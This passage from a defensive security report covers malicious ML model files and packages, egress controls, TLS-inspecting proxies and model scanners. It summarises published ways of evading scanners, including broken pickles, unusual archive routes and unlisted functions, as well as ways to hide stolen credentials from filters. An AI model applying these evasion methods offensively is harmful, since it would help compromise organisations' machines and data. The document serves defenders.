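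A short delay before copying new versions to the mirror would have kept out the harmful versions of both Axios and LiteLLM. Arenas and colleagues also considered a short delay but warned that a long one withholds security fixes and makes the mirror less useful to researchers, who often adopt new packages early. For example, a mirror that had stopped at PyTorch 2.5.1 would still offer a version whose restricted loading mode attackers could bypass. A reasonable compromise is to delay ordinary releases by a few days and let a reviewer approve urgent fixes sooner.

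Mirrors can also keep files that the original site has removed. *IntelliRadar* (2024) found over 1,000 malicious packages on public mirrors of PyPI, including 781 on a mirror at Tsinghua University and 168 on one run by Tencent. New packages spread to the mirrors quickly, but nobody formally notifies the mirrors when PyPI removes one. A company's private mirror would have the same fault if it only added files, so its operator needs to check it regularly against the registry's removals. This check matters more when jobs pin their versions, because a pinned job will keep loading the bad version until someone changes the pin.

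### Experience in secure research environments

The best evidence on how people work under such rules comes from trusted research environments. These are closed computer systems in which approved researchers analyse sensitive data, such as health records, and take out only results that staff have checked. They normally block internet access, and many have done so for years.

For *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (2022), Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues interviewed 22 operators, most of them in the UK. Of the 19 environments for which they report import rules, 12 allowed researchers to bring in both code and data, three allowed only code, two allowed only data, and one allowed neither. A gatekeeper usually had to approve each import, checking it by hand with the help of virus scans, code analysis and sometimes a trial run in a sandbox.

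This import procedure fits poorly with programming, because programmers repeatedly make small changes and run the code. Kavianpour and colleagues report that importing code after each small change can be "extremely time-consuming" for staff or researchers. They recommend better tools for checking imports, and isolating projects from one another so that a bad import does less damage.

*Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) reports that, after obtaining access, researchers found the procedures for imports and outputs the most unclear and bureaucratic. Many also believed that obtaining access took more than 12 months, but that figure is for permission to use the data and doesn't measure the delay caused by a network block.

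DARE UK (2024), a British programme that supports these environments, listed the inability to install software or use online tools among researchers' main difficulties. It also found "almost no capability" for AI research on sensitive data, which it attributed to missing development tools and immature procedures for checking that a trained model doesn't reveal personal data. A shortage of graphics processors was a further difficulty. Allowing internet access would therefore have solved only part of the problem, and DARE UK considered the environments right to restrict it.

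The situation has improved since then. DARE UK surveyed 63 organisations in 2025 and found that they supported nearly 7,000 active projects a year. Support for training AI models was growing, although capacity still varied. Much research can evidently go on without open internet access.

*AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (2020), an interview study at the Dutch bank ING, found that data scientists working with sensitive data could use only the tools available inside the organisation. Someone had to approve every package and add it to a private repository. One interviewee described having to wait before trying important new AI technologies.

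None of these studies measured how many days a user waits for a package or a model, or how much work a team loses as a result. There seems to be no published figure for either. The evidence shows that cutting outbound access burdens teams, and that much of the burden comes from importing files. To measure its own delays, a company will have to record when people request files and when they receive them.

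Experience in research environments may also overstate the burden on an ordinary company. Their users have to wait for data permissions and for checks on every result, and neither delay comes from blocking outbound traffic. Access to packages also varies among these environments, because the UK's shared specification, SATRE's *Computing technology and Information Security*, treats access to public package repositories or an internal mirror as optional. A company with a good mirror could be more convenient to work in than many of them.

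### When people work around the rules

A block that slows people down can push them towards less secure ways of working. Arenas and colleagues call this a "workaround breach", in which well-meaning researchers evade a security measure to make their work easier, for example by copying a dataset to their own device. They considered it one of the most significant risks in Tier 2. Classifying data as more sensitive than it is makes the problem worse, because users stop seeing a good reason for the restrictions.

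The obvious way around a network block is to load the model on another machine. A data scientist who can't download a model on the company's server might try it on a laptop with saved passwords and open internet access. The firewall would record no violation, and malicious code in the model could steal those passwords.

Workarounds for security controls appear to be common. ITPro's *Majority of engineers bypass security controls to do their job* reports that 83% of 1,000 IT, security and engineering staff surveyed in North America admitted to evading controls to get their work done. This is weak evidence about blocked downloads, because the survey covered controls of every kind and Tailscale, which commissioned it, sells network access products.

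The operators whom Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed described no reportable data breaches, and only two acknowledged lapses in procedure. That is reassuring, though operators can report only what they have noticed. Their users also have unusually strong reasons to comply, including training, signed agreements and the threat of penalties. According to the RSE TRE Community notes, researchers put up with the limitations because they have no other way to use the data. A company's data scientists often do have another way, so they may work around the restrictions more often than experience in research environments suggests.

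### Separating exploration from production

Most of these problems affect exploratory work. A production service runs a fixed model with fixed packages, so its operators can prepare both in advance. Microsoft's *Secure managed online endpoints by using network isolation* treats extra outbound rules for a deployed model as optional. A customer moving to a managed network needs them only if the model uses private resources other than Azure's storage, password and key store, and container registry.

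A team can therefore keep two environments. In the exploration environment, people can download what they like, but the machines are disposable and have no customer data or valuable credentials. The production environment has the customer data, can load only pinned files from the mirror, and has no other outbound access.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this could save. Suppose that 20 data scientists each request two new packages or models a month, and that each request costs three hours of the requester's time and one hour of a reviewer's. At $100 an hour, the yearly cost is

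*20 × 2 × 12 × (3 + 1) × $100 = $192,000*

The block in the earlier illustration prevented 58.5% of the expected loss. To prevent more loss than it costs, it would need an expected loss without the block of at least

*$192,000 ÷ 0.585 ≈ $328,000 a year*

Now suppose that the team splits its work, and that only one request in ten concerns production. The yearly cost falls to $19,200. If 80% of the expected loss is in production and the block prevents the same share of it as before, the break-even point becomes

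*$19,200 ÷ (0.80 × 0.585) ≈ $41,000 a year*

The split gives up protection against a fifth of the expected loss but removes nine-tenths of the cost. This calculation omits the expense of running two environments, which could be considerable for a small team.

The saving depends on keeping valuable data out of the exploration environment, which is often the hardest part. A data scientist can't easily judge a fraud model without real transactions, and the ING study found that teams trained models on real production data. One solution is to explore with artificial data. Kavianpour and colleagues mention OpenSAFELY, a British platform for patient records, where researchers write their analysis against dummy data and submit the finished script to run on the real records. Arenas and colleagues describe a similar split, where a project replaces names and other identifiers in a strict environment,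 then moves the altered data to a less strict one.

The exploration environment is also where a stranger's model runs for the first time, so most payloads would run there. A payload like Sleepy Pickle could alter another model in the same program, and the team might then move the altered model to production. To prevent this, the team can carry over only its own reviewed code, fetch the original model from the mirror and repeat the training in production. Repeating a long training run is expensive, so some teams will prefer to move the trained weights and accept the risk.

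Some production services also need to reach more than a few destinations. An application whose model searches the web or calls outside tools cannot run in full isolation, and its list of permitted sites may keep changing. The team can put the model in an isolated container and let a separate program make the outside requests, but the network rules then have to cover that program too.

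## Reading the content of outbound requests

Some machines have to contact a model hub while running untrusted code. A domain rule applies equally to their downloads and to a malicious payload's uploads. Application-layer inspection can separate the two because it filters each request by content as well as destination.

A web request has four parts that such a rule can use. The method specifies the action. GET fetches something, HEAD fetches only details about it, and POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE normally create, change or remove something. The path identifies a page or file within the site. Headers carry extra information, such as an access token, and the body holds any data the program is sending.

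HTTPS encrypts all four. AWS's *How does Network Firewall Proxy work?* warns that rules on the method or path don't match HTTPS requests unless the customer turns on decryption. A rule meant to block uploads could therefore look correct in the settings but have no effect on most traffic.

One organisation wanted to download multilingual-e5-large, a model for comparing texts, but its firewall could not filter requests by method. Its administrators would therefore permit Hugging Face only if downloads never sent data. A user asked for official confirmation of this in *[Network Access Inquiry] Confirming GET-only Requests to huggingface.co for Firewall Whitelisting*, a post on Hugging Face's forum. Such a confirmation would have covered only the official download tool, and once the domain is open, a payload can send a POST request whatever that tool does.

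### How TLS interception works

To read HTTPS traffic, an organisation needs a proxy, a machine that makes requests on behalf of others. Normally the proxy can only pass the encrypted data along, because a website proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority that the program trusts, and the proxy can't produce one. TLS interception makes the program trust an authority that the proxy controls, so that the proxy can produce certificates the program accepts.

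AWS's *Securing Egress Architectures with Network Firewall Proxy* (2025) describes the sequence for Amazon's own product:

1. An administrator creates a certificate authority for the proxy and adds its root certificate to the list that the machine trusts.
2. A program asks the proxy to connect it to huggingface.co. The proxy checks the name against its rules and looks up the address only if they permit the name.
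3. The proxy generates a certificate in the name of huggingface.co, signs it and presents it to the program.
4. The program accepts the certificate and sends its request, which the proxy decrypts.
5. The proxy checks the method, path and other details. If a rule refuses the request, it goes no further.
6. The proxy encrypts a permitted request again, in a separate TLS session with the real site.
7. The proxy can also check the site's answer before passing it back.

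Decrypting requests also helps against domain fronting and Underminr, which use a permitted name to reach another site. The proxy can compare the names in the original connection request, the handshake and the Host header, and refuse the request if they differ. AWS (2025) lists protection against forged server names as one of the product's purposes.

Programs must be configured to use this proxy, which on Linux means setting environment variables. A payload can ignore those variables and try to connect directly. AWS cautions that the proxy's rules don't apply to traffic that a network routes to the NAT gateway without going through the proxy, so the machine should have no route out except the proxy. This is possible because the machine needs to reach only the proxy.

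### A rule set for a model hub

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents, refuses every connection that its rules don't list. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, a rule can specify a host, the permitted methods and paths, and the programs that may connect. Rules that refuse a request override rules that allow it.

Suppose that a machine needs only multilingual-e5-large, which an account named intfloat publishes. *Getting a File ID from the Hugging Face Hub* gives the form of a download address: the account, the repository, the word "resolve", the branch and the file. The download also uses other hosts. *Download via Xet*, a forum thread from July 2026, lists nine, of which huggingface.co handles permissions and file details and the rest store or deliver the data. The team could write these rules:

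| Host | Methods | Path | Program | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface.co | GET, HEAD | `/intfloat/multilingual-e5-large/resolve/**` | Download tool | Allow |
| huggingface.co | GET, HEAD | `/api/models/intfloat/multilingual-e5-large` and anything below it | Download tool | Allow |
| The eight other hosts | GET, HEAD | Any | Download tool | Allow |
| All nine hosts | POST, PUT, PATCH, DELETE | Any | Any | Refuse |
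| Everything else | Any | Any | Any | Refuse |

The fourth row repeats part of the fifth, but it keeps uploads closed if someone later loosens one of the rows above it.

Rules that name the repository also limit what a payload can fetch. The js-logger-pack script downloaded its main program from a separate Hugging Face repository, and these rules would block that download. They would not stop the backdoor that Rapid7 found, because it was in the same repository as the model. Requiring a reviewed commit hash in the path, instead of a branch name, would at least keep out files that the publisher added later. The storage hosts need a looser rule because their paths contain file identifiers instead of repository names.

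The restriction by program is weaker than it looks. OpenShell identifies a program by the location of its executable file. A Python download script and a pickle payload both run inside the Python interpreter, so the rule may treat them as the same program. Using a separate download tool avoids this, but the payload can start that tool itself. NHIMG's *AI agent sandboxing fails when trusted tools become attack paths* makes the same criticism of OpenShell, that a malicious package could use permitted tools such as git or npm to move data out. Under the rules above, however, a payload that started the download tool could use it only to download the approved model.

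Two OpenShell settings can disable this filtering without being noticed. In audit mode, the proxy logs forbidden requests but lets them through. If a rule doesn't specify a protocol, the proxy passes the traffic on without reading it. A quick way to check that the rules are in force is to attempt a harmless upload that they should block.

### What happens to a payload that uploads credentials

A domain allowlist that included Hugging Face did not stop the payload in the fake models of November 2026 from using its own write token to save stolen credentials to the attacker's repository. With the rules above in place, the payload would still run and collect the credentials. If it connected to huggingface.co from an unlisted program, the connection would fail immediately. Otherwise, the proxy would present its own certificate. If the payload rejected the certificate, it would send nothing. If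 it accepted the certificate, it would send a POST request, which the proxy would refuse and log.

ThreatRoundup recommends a narrower rule that blocks POST requests to `/api/models/*/commit/`. That rule would have stopped this payload, but an attacker can write to the hub in other ways. Commits to datasets use a different path, and js-logger-pack sent its stolen files to a dataset. Hugging Face's *Hub API Endpoints* includes a request that creates a collection with a free-text description, which could easily hold a stolen key. For large files, according to *Upload protocol*, the client groups the data into blocks of about 64 megabytes, sends each block to the storage service, and then sends a record of how the blocks form files. Hugging Face's *Xet documentation* shows that this record is also sent by POST and needs a write token. Refusing every write method on every host covers all these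 routes.

Blocking writes is harder for a team that publishes its own models. The proxy can allow commits to the team's repositories by path, but a request that uploads a block identifies it only by a hash, so the proxy can't tell whose repository the block is for. It would still block a commit to an attacker's repository. Publishing from a separate machine that never loads outside models is simpler. A private network link to the hub does not remove the need for these rules, because sign-in and commit requests must still go to huggingface.co over the internet.

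Some downloads can also send information to an attacker. In principle, an attacker could publish many small repositories, have the payload download certain ones, and see which were chosen from the download counts the hub displays. This would be very slow, and allowing only named repositories prevents it. On other sites, a GET request can submit data directly, as with Google Forms, so a team has to check what each permitted site does with such requests.

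Interception can also keep credentials off the machine. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced a feature that adds credentials to requests after they leave the sandbox, and OpenShell can similarly replace a placeholder with the real key. A payload that searched the environment variables would then find nothing it could use elsewhere. It could still send requests through the proxy with the team's credentials, but only requests that the rules permit.

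In the earlier illustration, theft through permitted services raised the remaining loss from 41.5% to 59.5%. Inspection that blocked all such theft would bring it back to 41.5%.

### Searching requests for secrets

Where a machine has to send data, the proxy can search the body of each request for sensitive material. Software that does this is usually called data-loss prevention (DLP) software. It might look for passages from confidential documents or for text with a known form, such as Amazon access key IDs, many of which start with "AKIA".

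Reading requests works only if the filter can recognise the data. The November payload converted its results to base64, a common way of writing data with 64 printable characters. On its own, "AKIA" becomes "QUtJQQ==". In a longer text, the result depends on how many characters come before it, because base64 converts three bytes at a time. A filter can decode the text before searching it, but the attacker can then add another layer of encoding.

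The search fails if the data is encrypted. The LiteLLM payload encrypted the credentials before sending them, and without the key the result looks like random bytes. A filter could block everything that looks random, but compressed files look similar, so it would also block a lot of legitimate traffic.

Model weights are an even better place to hide stolen data. HiddenLayer's researchers hid ransomware in the least significant bits of a model's weights, and a payload could hide stolen credentials in a newly trained model the same way. If the team then published the model, a content filter would almost certainly miss the credentials, and the attacker could download the model and extract them.

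Authensor (2026), which sells a tool that controls the actions of AI agents, argues that rules on request methods and paths avoid the problem because they don't depend on recognising the data. This argument is convincing for a machine that never needs to upload anything. On other machines, DLP is still worth having against accidental leaks and careless attackers.

### Programs that reject the proxy's certificate

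Interception breaks any program that doesn't trust the proxy's certificate authority. Adding the authority to the operating system's list of trusted authorities is often not enough, because many programs use their own list. ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, could not download protein structures at a university that inspects its traffic, because it used a list supplied with Python instead of the system's.

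Anthropic's *Use Claude Science on a corporate network* shows how much work TLS inspection can require for a single application. The administrator must provide one certificate file for the application's own connections and another, built differently, for packages from the conda registry. Packages installed with pip may also need the certificate in the operating system's certificate list. The application's local research connectors don't work behind TLS inspection. JFrog's *Limitations and Troubleshooting* adds that some Python tools reject a proxy certificate that doesn't meet the technical standard, although recent versions of pip are unaffected.

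Downloads from Hugging Face can fail halfway for a similar reason. A Python program fetches the model's details, while a separate component written in Rust transfers the large files. If the two don't trust the same certificate authorities, the small files can download while the weights fail.

Users may be tempted to turn off certificate checks to get the download working. That is worse than having no interception, because the program would then accept a certificate from any impostor on the network. It is safer to add the proxy's certificate authority to each program's trusted list, or to exempt the destination from decryption, although the proxy then can't read its traffic.

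### Large files and other protocols

The proxy has to decrypt and re-encrypt every byte of a model. For a 140-gigabyte model, a proxy that can process one gigabit per second would need

*140 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1,120 seconds*

or about 19 minutes. Ten machines downloading the model through it at once would wait more than three hours. Larger systems reduce the delay. In AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration*, the stated capacity of Amazon's main network firewall is up to 100 gigabits per second in each data-centre zone. Customers pay for that capacity, however, and Databricks' *Data exfiltration protection* includes a firewall charge for each gigabyte among the costs of such a setup.

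An internal mirror solves most of this, since each model passes through the proxy only once. The team could instead exempt the hosts that deliver the files and inspect only traffic to huggingface.co and the storage service that accepts uploads. It would first have to confirm that the exempted hosts accept no uploads, and it would lose the protection against domain fronting on those hosts.

Many inspecting proxies also handle only web traffic. InfoQ (2025) reports this as a main limitation of Amazon's proxy, and AWS's *Limits of the proxy service for the public preview* warns that HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 connections may fail. The fake Qwen2 model opened a plain connection to port 11014, which would bypass such a proxy. An ordinary firewall therefore has to block everything that doesn't go through the proxy, with a separate rule for any database connection the job needs. DNS also needs its own controls,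 because lookups through Amazon's standard resolver don't pass through the network firewall.

A payload that deletes files, encrypts them or alters the model in memory sends no request, so the proxy has nothing to inspect.

### The risk from the proxy itself

A proxy that decrypts everything is an attractive target because passwords, access tokens and private data pass through it in readable form. Anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the proxy's certificate authority. Programs behind the proxy no longer see the real sites' certificates, so they depend on the proxy to check them. The NSA published an advisory on managing these risks, which CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) recommended to administrators. Farrell (2018) listed privacy and legal objections among the obstacles to decrypting a company's traffic.

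The risk is smaller on machines that only load models. Nobody should use them for private email or banking, so inspection exposes less personal information. The team can give those machines their own certificate authority and keep it off staff laptops, so a stolen key would work against only a few machines. It can also log the method and path of each request without storing the body.

### Whether teams are adopting inspection

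Suppliers have been adding these tools. AWS announced its proxy in November 2025, and Cloudflare added HTTPS interception to its sandboxes in April 2026. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) recommends allowing GET requests and blocking POST and PUT where they could carry data out. Suppliers disagree on whether decryption should be the normal approach. Vercel built its firewall to read the server name without decrypting the traffic, because web proxies break the connections that databases such as Redis and Postgres use.

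There seems to be no independent evidence that customers are moving towards this kind of inspection. No published survey or usage figure shows how many teams inspect requests from machines that load models. Anthropic's instructions for particular inspection products, and the ChimeraX fault, suggest that TLS interception is fairly common on office and university networks. But organisations were already decrypting traffic on those networks in 2018, so this is not evidence of a recent shift, and it is little evidence of what happens on build machines or training clusters.

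Databricks and AWS advise customers to combine inspection with other controls. Databricks lists outbound inspection as one of five layers and warns that "No single layer is sufficient on its own." AWS suggests starting with DNS filtering and threat detection, then adding a network firewall and rules that limit which accounts a workload can use. One such rule blocks requests sent to Amazon's storage service through the customer's private connection unless the storage belongs to the customer's organisation. This prevents access to an attacker's storage account over that connection without a proxy having to decrypt traffic.

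Both companies sell the layers they recommend, but their advice is sound for payloads in models because network rules don't change what a payload can read. Databricks therefore combines its network controls with permissions on individual tables, rows and columns, so a payload has less to steal if a request gets through.

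## Scanning model files before they are loaded

A model scanner looks for a malicious payload before anyone loads the file, whereas an egress block acts only after the payload has started running. If the scanner correctly flags a file and the user heeds the warning, this prevents all of the payload's harm, including harm that doesn't need network access.

### How a scanner reads a pickle

Loading a pickle would run any payload in it, so most scanners only read the instructions. They work roughly like this:

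1. The scanner locates the pickle. PyTorch normally stores it inside a ZIP archive, which the scanner has to open.
2. It reads the pickle's instructions in order without carrying them out.
3. Whenever an instruction imports a function or class, as GLOBAL does, the scanner records the name.
4. It compares the recorded names with a list and issues a verdict.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) compares three widely used scanners. ModelScan has a list of forbidden functions and passes anything that is not on it. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, has a list of permitted functions and flags everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, uses both kinds of list, marks a function on neither as suspicious, and leaves the user to judge.

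A scanner's list of forbidden functions is hard to complete, because many ordinary library functions eventually call a dangerous one. If the scanner uses a list of permitted functions instead, it will flag safe models whenever they use new library functions that aren't yet on the list, and machine-learning libraries keep adding functions that such models need.

Neither kind of list takes account of how a model uses a function. For example, Python's built-in `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but many files for YOLO models, which detect objects in images, use it to rebuild the model. Qin and colleagues examined 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in popular repositories. All 21 were harmless, and most were YOLO models that used `getattr` in this way.

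### Where the scanner runs

A scanner on the hub can protect everyone who downloads from it. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five scanners on Hugging Face: PickleScan, model scanners from JFrog and Protect AI, and the general malware scanners ClamAV and VirusTotal. Two other hubs, ModelScope and GitHub, did not flag the harmful test models the researchers uploaded, because neither has a scanner for models. A third, OpenCSG, has one but did not scan the files.

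People can still download a file that Hugging Face has labeled "unsafe". One of the 21 "unsafe" files came from a repository with about 600,000 downloads a month. The labels can also come too late. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe a malicious model that had 126 downloads when they detected it, within an hour of its upload. Attackers can also use the labels to test whether a file passes the scan before they deploy it.

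A scanner at a download proxy or an internal mirror can block a file, and the attacker can't see the result. The mirror's operator can also rescan stored files when the scanner improves. A scanner on the user's own machine covers files from any source, including a colleague's shared drive, but only if the user remembers to run it. Düzgün published a scanner of this kind for GGUF files, gguf-radar, which checks the chat template and looks for data hidden outside the weights.

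A scan result applies only to the version scanned. For example, a scan of the Mir2k models at upload would have found only clean chat templates, because the attacker replaced them later. A team can avoid this problem by scanning the pinned copy it will load.

Scanners also miss payloads in files they don't read. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (May 2026) describes a repository that copied an OpenAI release and had over 200,000 downloads. The malicious code was in a Python file that fetched a program for stealing credentials, so a scanner that reads only pickle files would have missed it.

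Scanners can also give wrong results for formats other than pickle. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes uploading one malicious pickle to Hugging Face under several file names. PickleScan flagged it when the name ended in .pkl or .pt, but reported "not a pickle" when it ended in .json or .keras. JFrog's scanner labelled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold code.

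### The nullifAI models

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that had passed Hugging Face's scans, and named the evasion method nullifAI. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, the payload identified the operating system and opened a reverse shell to a fixed IP address. Screenshots suggest the models had been online for more than eight months.

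The attacker deliberately broke the pickles. Python carries out a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so the payload ran before Python reached the broken part. PickleScan reported an error at that point and did not flag the dangerous function that came before it. The attacker also packed the files in an unusual archive format. Heise's *Hugging Face* reports that, according to the resulting labels, Protect AI's scanner and ClamAV found no problem and PickleScan apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle.

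The archive format also limited the danger, because PyTorch's normal loading function could not open it. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than an attack on real users. Hugging Face removed the models and improved PickleScan's handling of broken pickles.

An egress allowlist of domain names would have done better here than the scanners, because it would have blocked the connection to a numeric IP address.

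### Testing scanners with "The Art of Hide and Seek"

The nullifAI models exposed two weaknesses in one tool. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) systematically searched for such weaknesses in four scanners: the public versions of PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan, and Protect AI's online service.

The team first examined how a pickle can reach a victim's program. Model libraries accept many kinds of archive and compressed file, sometimes one inside another. The team traced the loading code of five libraries or groups of libraries, including PyTorch, NumPy and Keras, and found 22 routes from a model file to a pickle. For each, they built a file with a payload that any scanner should recognise, so a miss would mean the scanner had failed to find or read the pickle. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22.

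The team then looked for files that a model library accepts but a scanner can't process. A scanner uses its own code to open the archive and read the instructions, which is sometimes stricter than the library's code or incorrect. The team found nine such faults that could make a scanner stop early, seven of which worked against all four tools.

In the last test, the researchers searched Python's built-in libraries and three popular packages for functions that could do harm but might be missing from the lists. A program picked out candidates, and DeepSeek-V3, a language model, wrote code to exploit them. This produced 104 working examples, and the researchers added 29 by hand. Protect AI's scanner, the best of the four, missed 89% of the 133 functions, and the other three missed nearly all of them.

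| Weakness tested | Cases | Share that passed all four scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Routes the scanner does not follow | 22 | 86% |
| Files the scanner fails to process | 9 | 78% |
| Functions missing from the lists | 133 | At most 89% |

These percentages describe files that experts built to pass the scanners, so they don't measure how often scanners miss ordinary attacks, but they do show that a capable attacker had many options for evading them. Finding more unlisted functions has probably become easier since 2025, when DeepSeek-V3 did most of the searching, because much stronger models are now available.

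At least one attacker seems to have used a published weakness. The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 used PyTorch's old TAR layout, one of the 22 routes, seven months after Liu and colleagues described that route. Ali and Case believe this is its first documented use in a real attack.

### What the makers have fixed

PickleScan's maintainer has repaired many faults. Sonatype reported four in 2025, which the maintainer fixed promptly. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more, which JFrog reported on 29 June 2025 and the maintainer fixed on 2 September in version 0.0.31. Two of these three arose because PickleScan read files differently from PyTorch. It relied on the file's name where PyTorch examines the content, and it failed to scan damaged archives that PyTorch would still load. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-53875* describes another such difference in versions before 1.0.3, and this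 fault appears to match one of the nine processing faults.

Protect AI also updated its online scanner after Liu and colleagues reported some of their findings. The Keras developers closed one of the routes, but the developers of TorchServe, which serves PyTorch models, considered another an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one route in its NeMo library but left a second open because it could not fix it "without rendering the application unusable". Scanners therefore have to keep covering routes that library developers have no plans to close.

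In 2026, Ali and Case tested newer versions of the scanners, including PickleScan 1.0.4 and ModelScan 0.8.8, using 15 functions and ten loading cases from the earlier work. They also tested ModelAudit, a newer scanner.

| Scanner | Functions detected, of 15 | Loading cases detected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 7 | 2 |
| PickleScan | 11 | 3 |
| Fickling | 15 | 3 |
| ModelAudit | 14 | 5 |

The lists had clearly improved, but these totals overstate the improvement because five of the 15 were well-known ways of running code, which every tool caught. Of the other ten, PickleScan recognised six and ModelScan two. Progress on file formats was slower. All four tools missed the same five compressed files, and only ModelAudit caught the TAR layout that the fake Qwen2 model used.

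JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. This is sensible because several of these weaknesses make the scanner stop with an error, and the rule means the model is then rejected. But it would also block good models. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan could not finish analyzing 1.7% of files, and ModelScan failed on about 21%. The rule also does not help when a scanner overlooks a pickle and reports success.

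### The ShadowPickle test

Pradhan and colleagues found a weakness that better parsing would not fix. In ShadowPickle, the model file refers to a function that looks unfamiliar or harmless, and the code that makes it dangerous is elsewhere on the victim's machine. The victim must first install an extra package or download an extra file, which the model's instructions can request.

The team made 3,000 altered models, 1,000 for each of three variants. The first variant uses a little-known public package that can run commands, and the second uses a Python file supplied with the model. In the third, a harmful package replaces a standard Python component that scanners trust. The researchers ran five open tools on these models and on 3,000 unaltered ones. One tool, ModelTracer, runs the model and records what it does. Another, PyTorch's restricted loading mode, refuses functions outside its own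 list rather than scanning the model.

| Tool | Altered models flagged, of 3,000 | Unaltered models flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |

The five tools gave no warning in 48.5% of the tests on altered models. Fickling's perfect score means little, because it also flagged 94% of the unaltered models. The restricted mode caught every example of the first two variants but only 39 of the 1,000 examples that replaced a trusted component.

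The team also uploaded a few examples to Hugging Face. The site's version of PickleScan marked the first two variants as suspicious, but Hugging Face's other four scanners passed them. All five scanners passed the third variant.

This threat is less serious than the table suggests because it requires an extra installation. A harmful package can usually run its own code when someone installs or imports it, so a victim who installs one may be compromised before loading the model. This does not apply to the variant with a public package, because that package can be legitimate. Requests to install packages are also fairly unusual. Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 files listing packages to install in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories.

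The researchers propose that tools check whether Python's standard components come from their normal location. When the researchers added this check themselves, the restricted mode caught all 3,000 altered models and raised no extra false alarms. They don't report that any tool maker has adopted it.

### Misses and false alarms on other models

Attackers don't always try to avoid scanners, so tests on files from public hubs give a better idea of scanners' everyday performance. Ali and Case used their own tool, ModelShield, to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield runs each model in an isolated process and monitors its requests to the operating system for harmful sequences, such as reading a credentials file and then sending a similar amount of data over the network.

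ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 12 of them, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so most were probably experiments. The comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 include only models it had detected.

Two other sets help correct for this. *PickleBall* (2025), which proposes a loader with its own lists of permitted functions, supplied 252 good models and 84 labelled malicious. Qin and colleagues assembled 959 good and 92 malicious files, many of them from the same source.

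| Scanner | Malicious files missed, PickleBall set | Good files flagged, PickleBall set | Malicious files missed, Qin's set | Good files flagged, Qin's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 11% | 6% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 6% | 6% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 2% | 36% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 44% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
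| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0.7% |

Each scanner's figures for Qin's set exclude the files it failed to analyse, which improves ModelScan's results the most. Fickling's two miss rates differ so much that the teams probably ran it differently. PickleScan's false-alarm rate depends on which harmless models are tested. It was zero in the ShadowPickle test, where the researchers had removed any model that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged, and 28.7% in Qin's set, which deliberately included files that Hugging Face had not scanned.

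ModelShield is better at catching harmful files than its miss rate suggests. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran but did only harmless things, such as printing a message, and one contained no payload. Most of the rest were faulty or needed software that the test machine lacked. A more serious limit is that ModelShield, like other tools that trace a running model, can miss a payload that does not run until a certain date. It would probably also miss Sleepy Pickle, which needs no unusual request to the operating system.

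DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, tries to reduce false alarms by considering how a model uses each function. It follows the pickle's instructions on a simulated stack, without running anything dangerous, and passes the relevant steps to a language model to judge. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the older scanners. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the scanner made no mistakes on the set, but with GPT-4.1 nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

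### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious models are rare enough. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face in November 2026 found five malicious repositories among 226,310 that contained GGUF files. Suppose that a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The 0.1% is illustrative, not measured. The number of false alarms would be

*(226,310 − 5) × 0.001 ≈ 226*

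and the share of alarms that are correct would be

*5 ÷ (5 + 226) ≈ 2%*

For half of the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one repository in 45,000. None of the tests above used enough harmless models to establish a rate that low. DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% was measured on pickle files. If that rate held here, the scanner would raise about 1,584 false alarms, and only 0.3% of all alarms would be correct.

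Measurements on real models show the same problem. Ali and Case ran the four older scanners on 10,000 of their models. Together the scanners flagged 565, of which a manual check confirmed eight (1.4%) as malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight.

Scanners raise many alarms on Hugging Face. According to The Next Web (2026), Protect AI had examined more than four million models and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. Qin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had marked 2,998 of 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories, about a third, with "caution". Liu and colleagues warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which users who repeatedly see false alarms stop reading the warnings.

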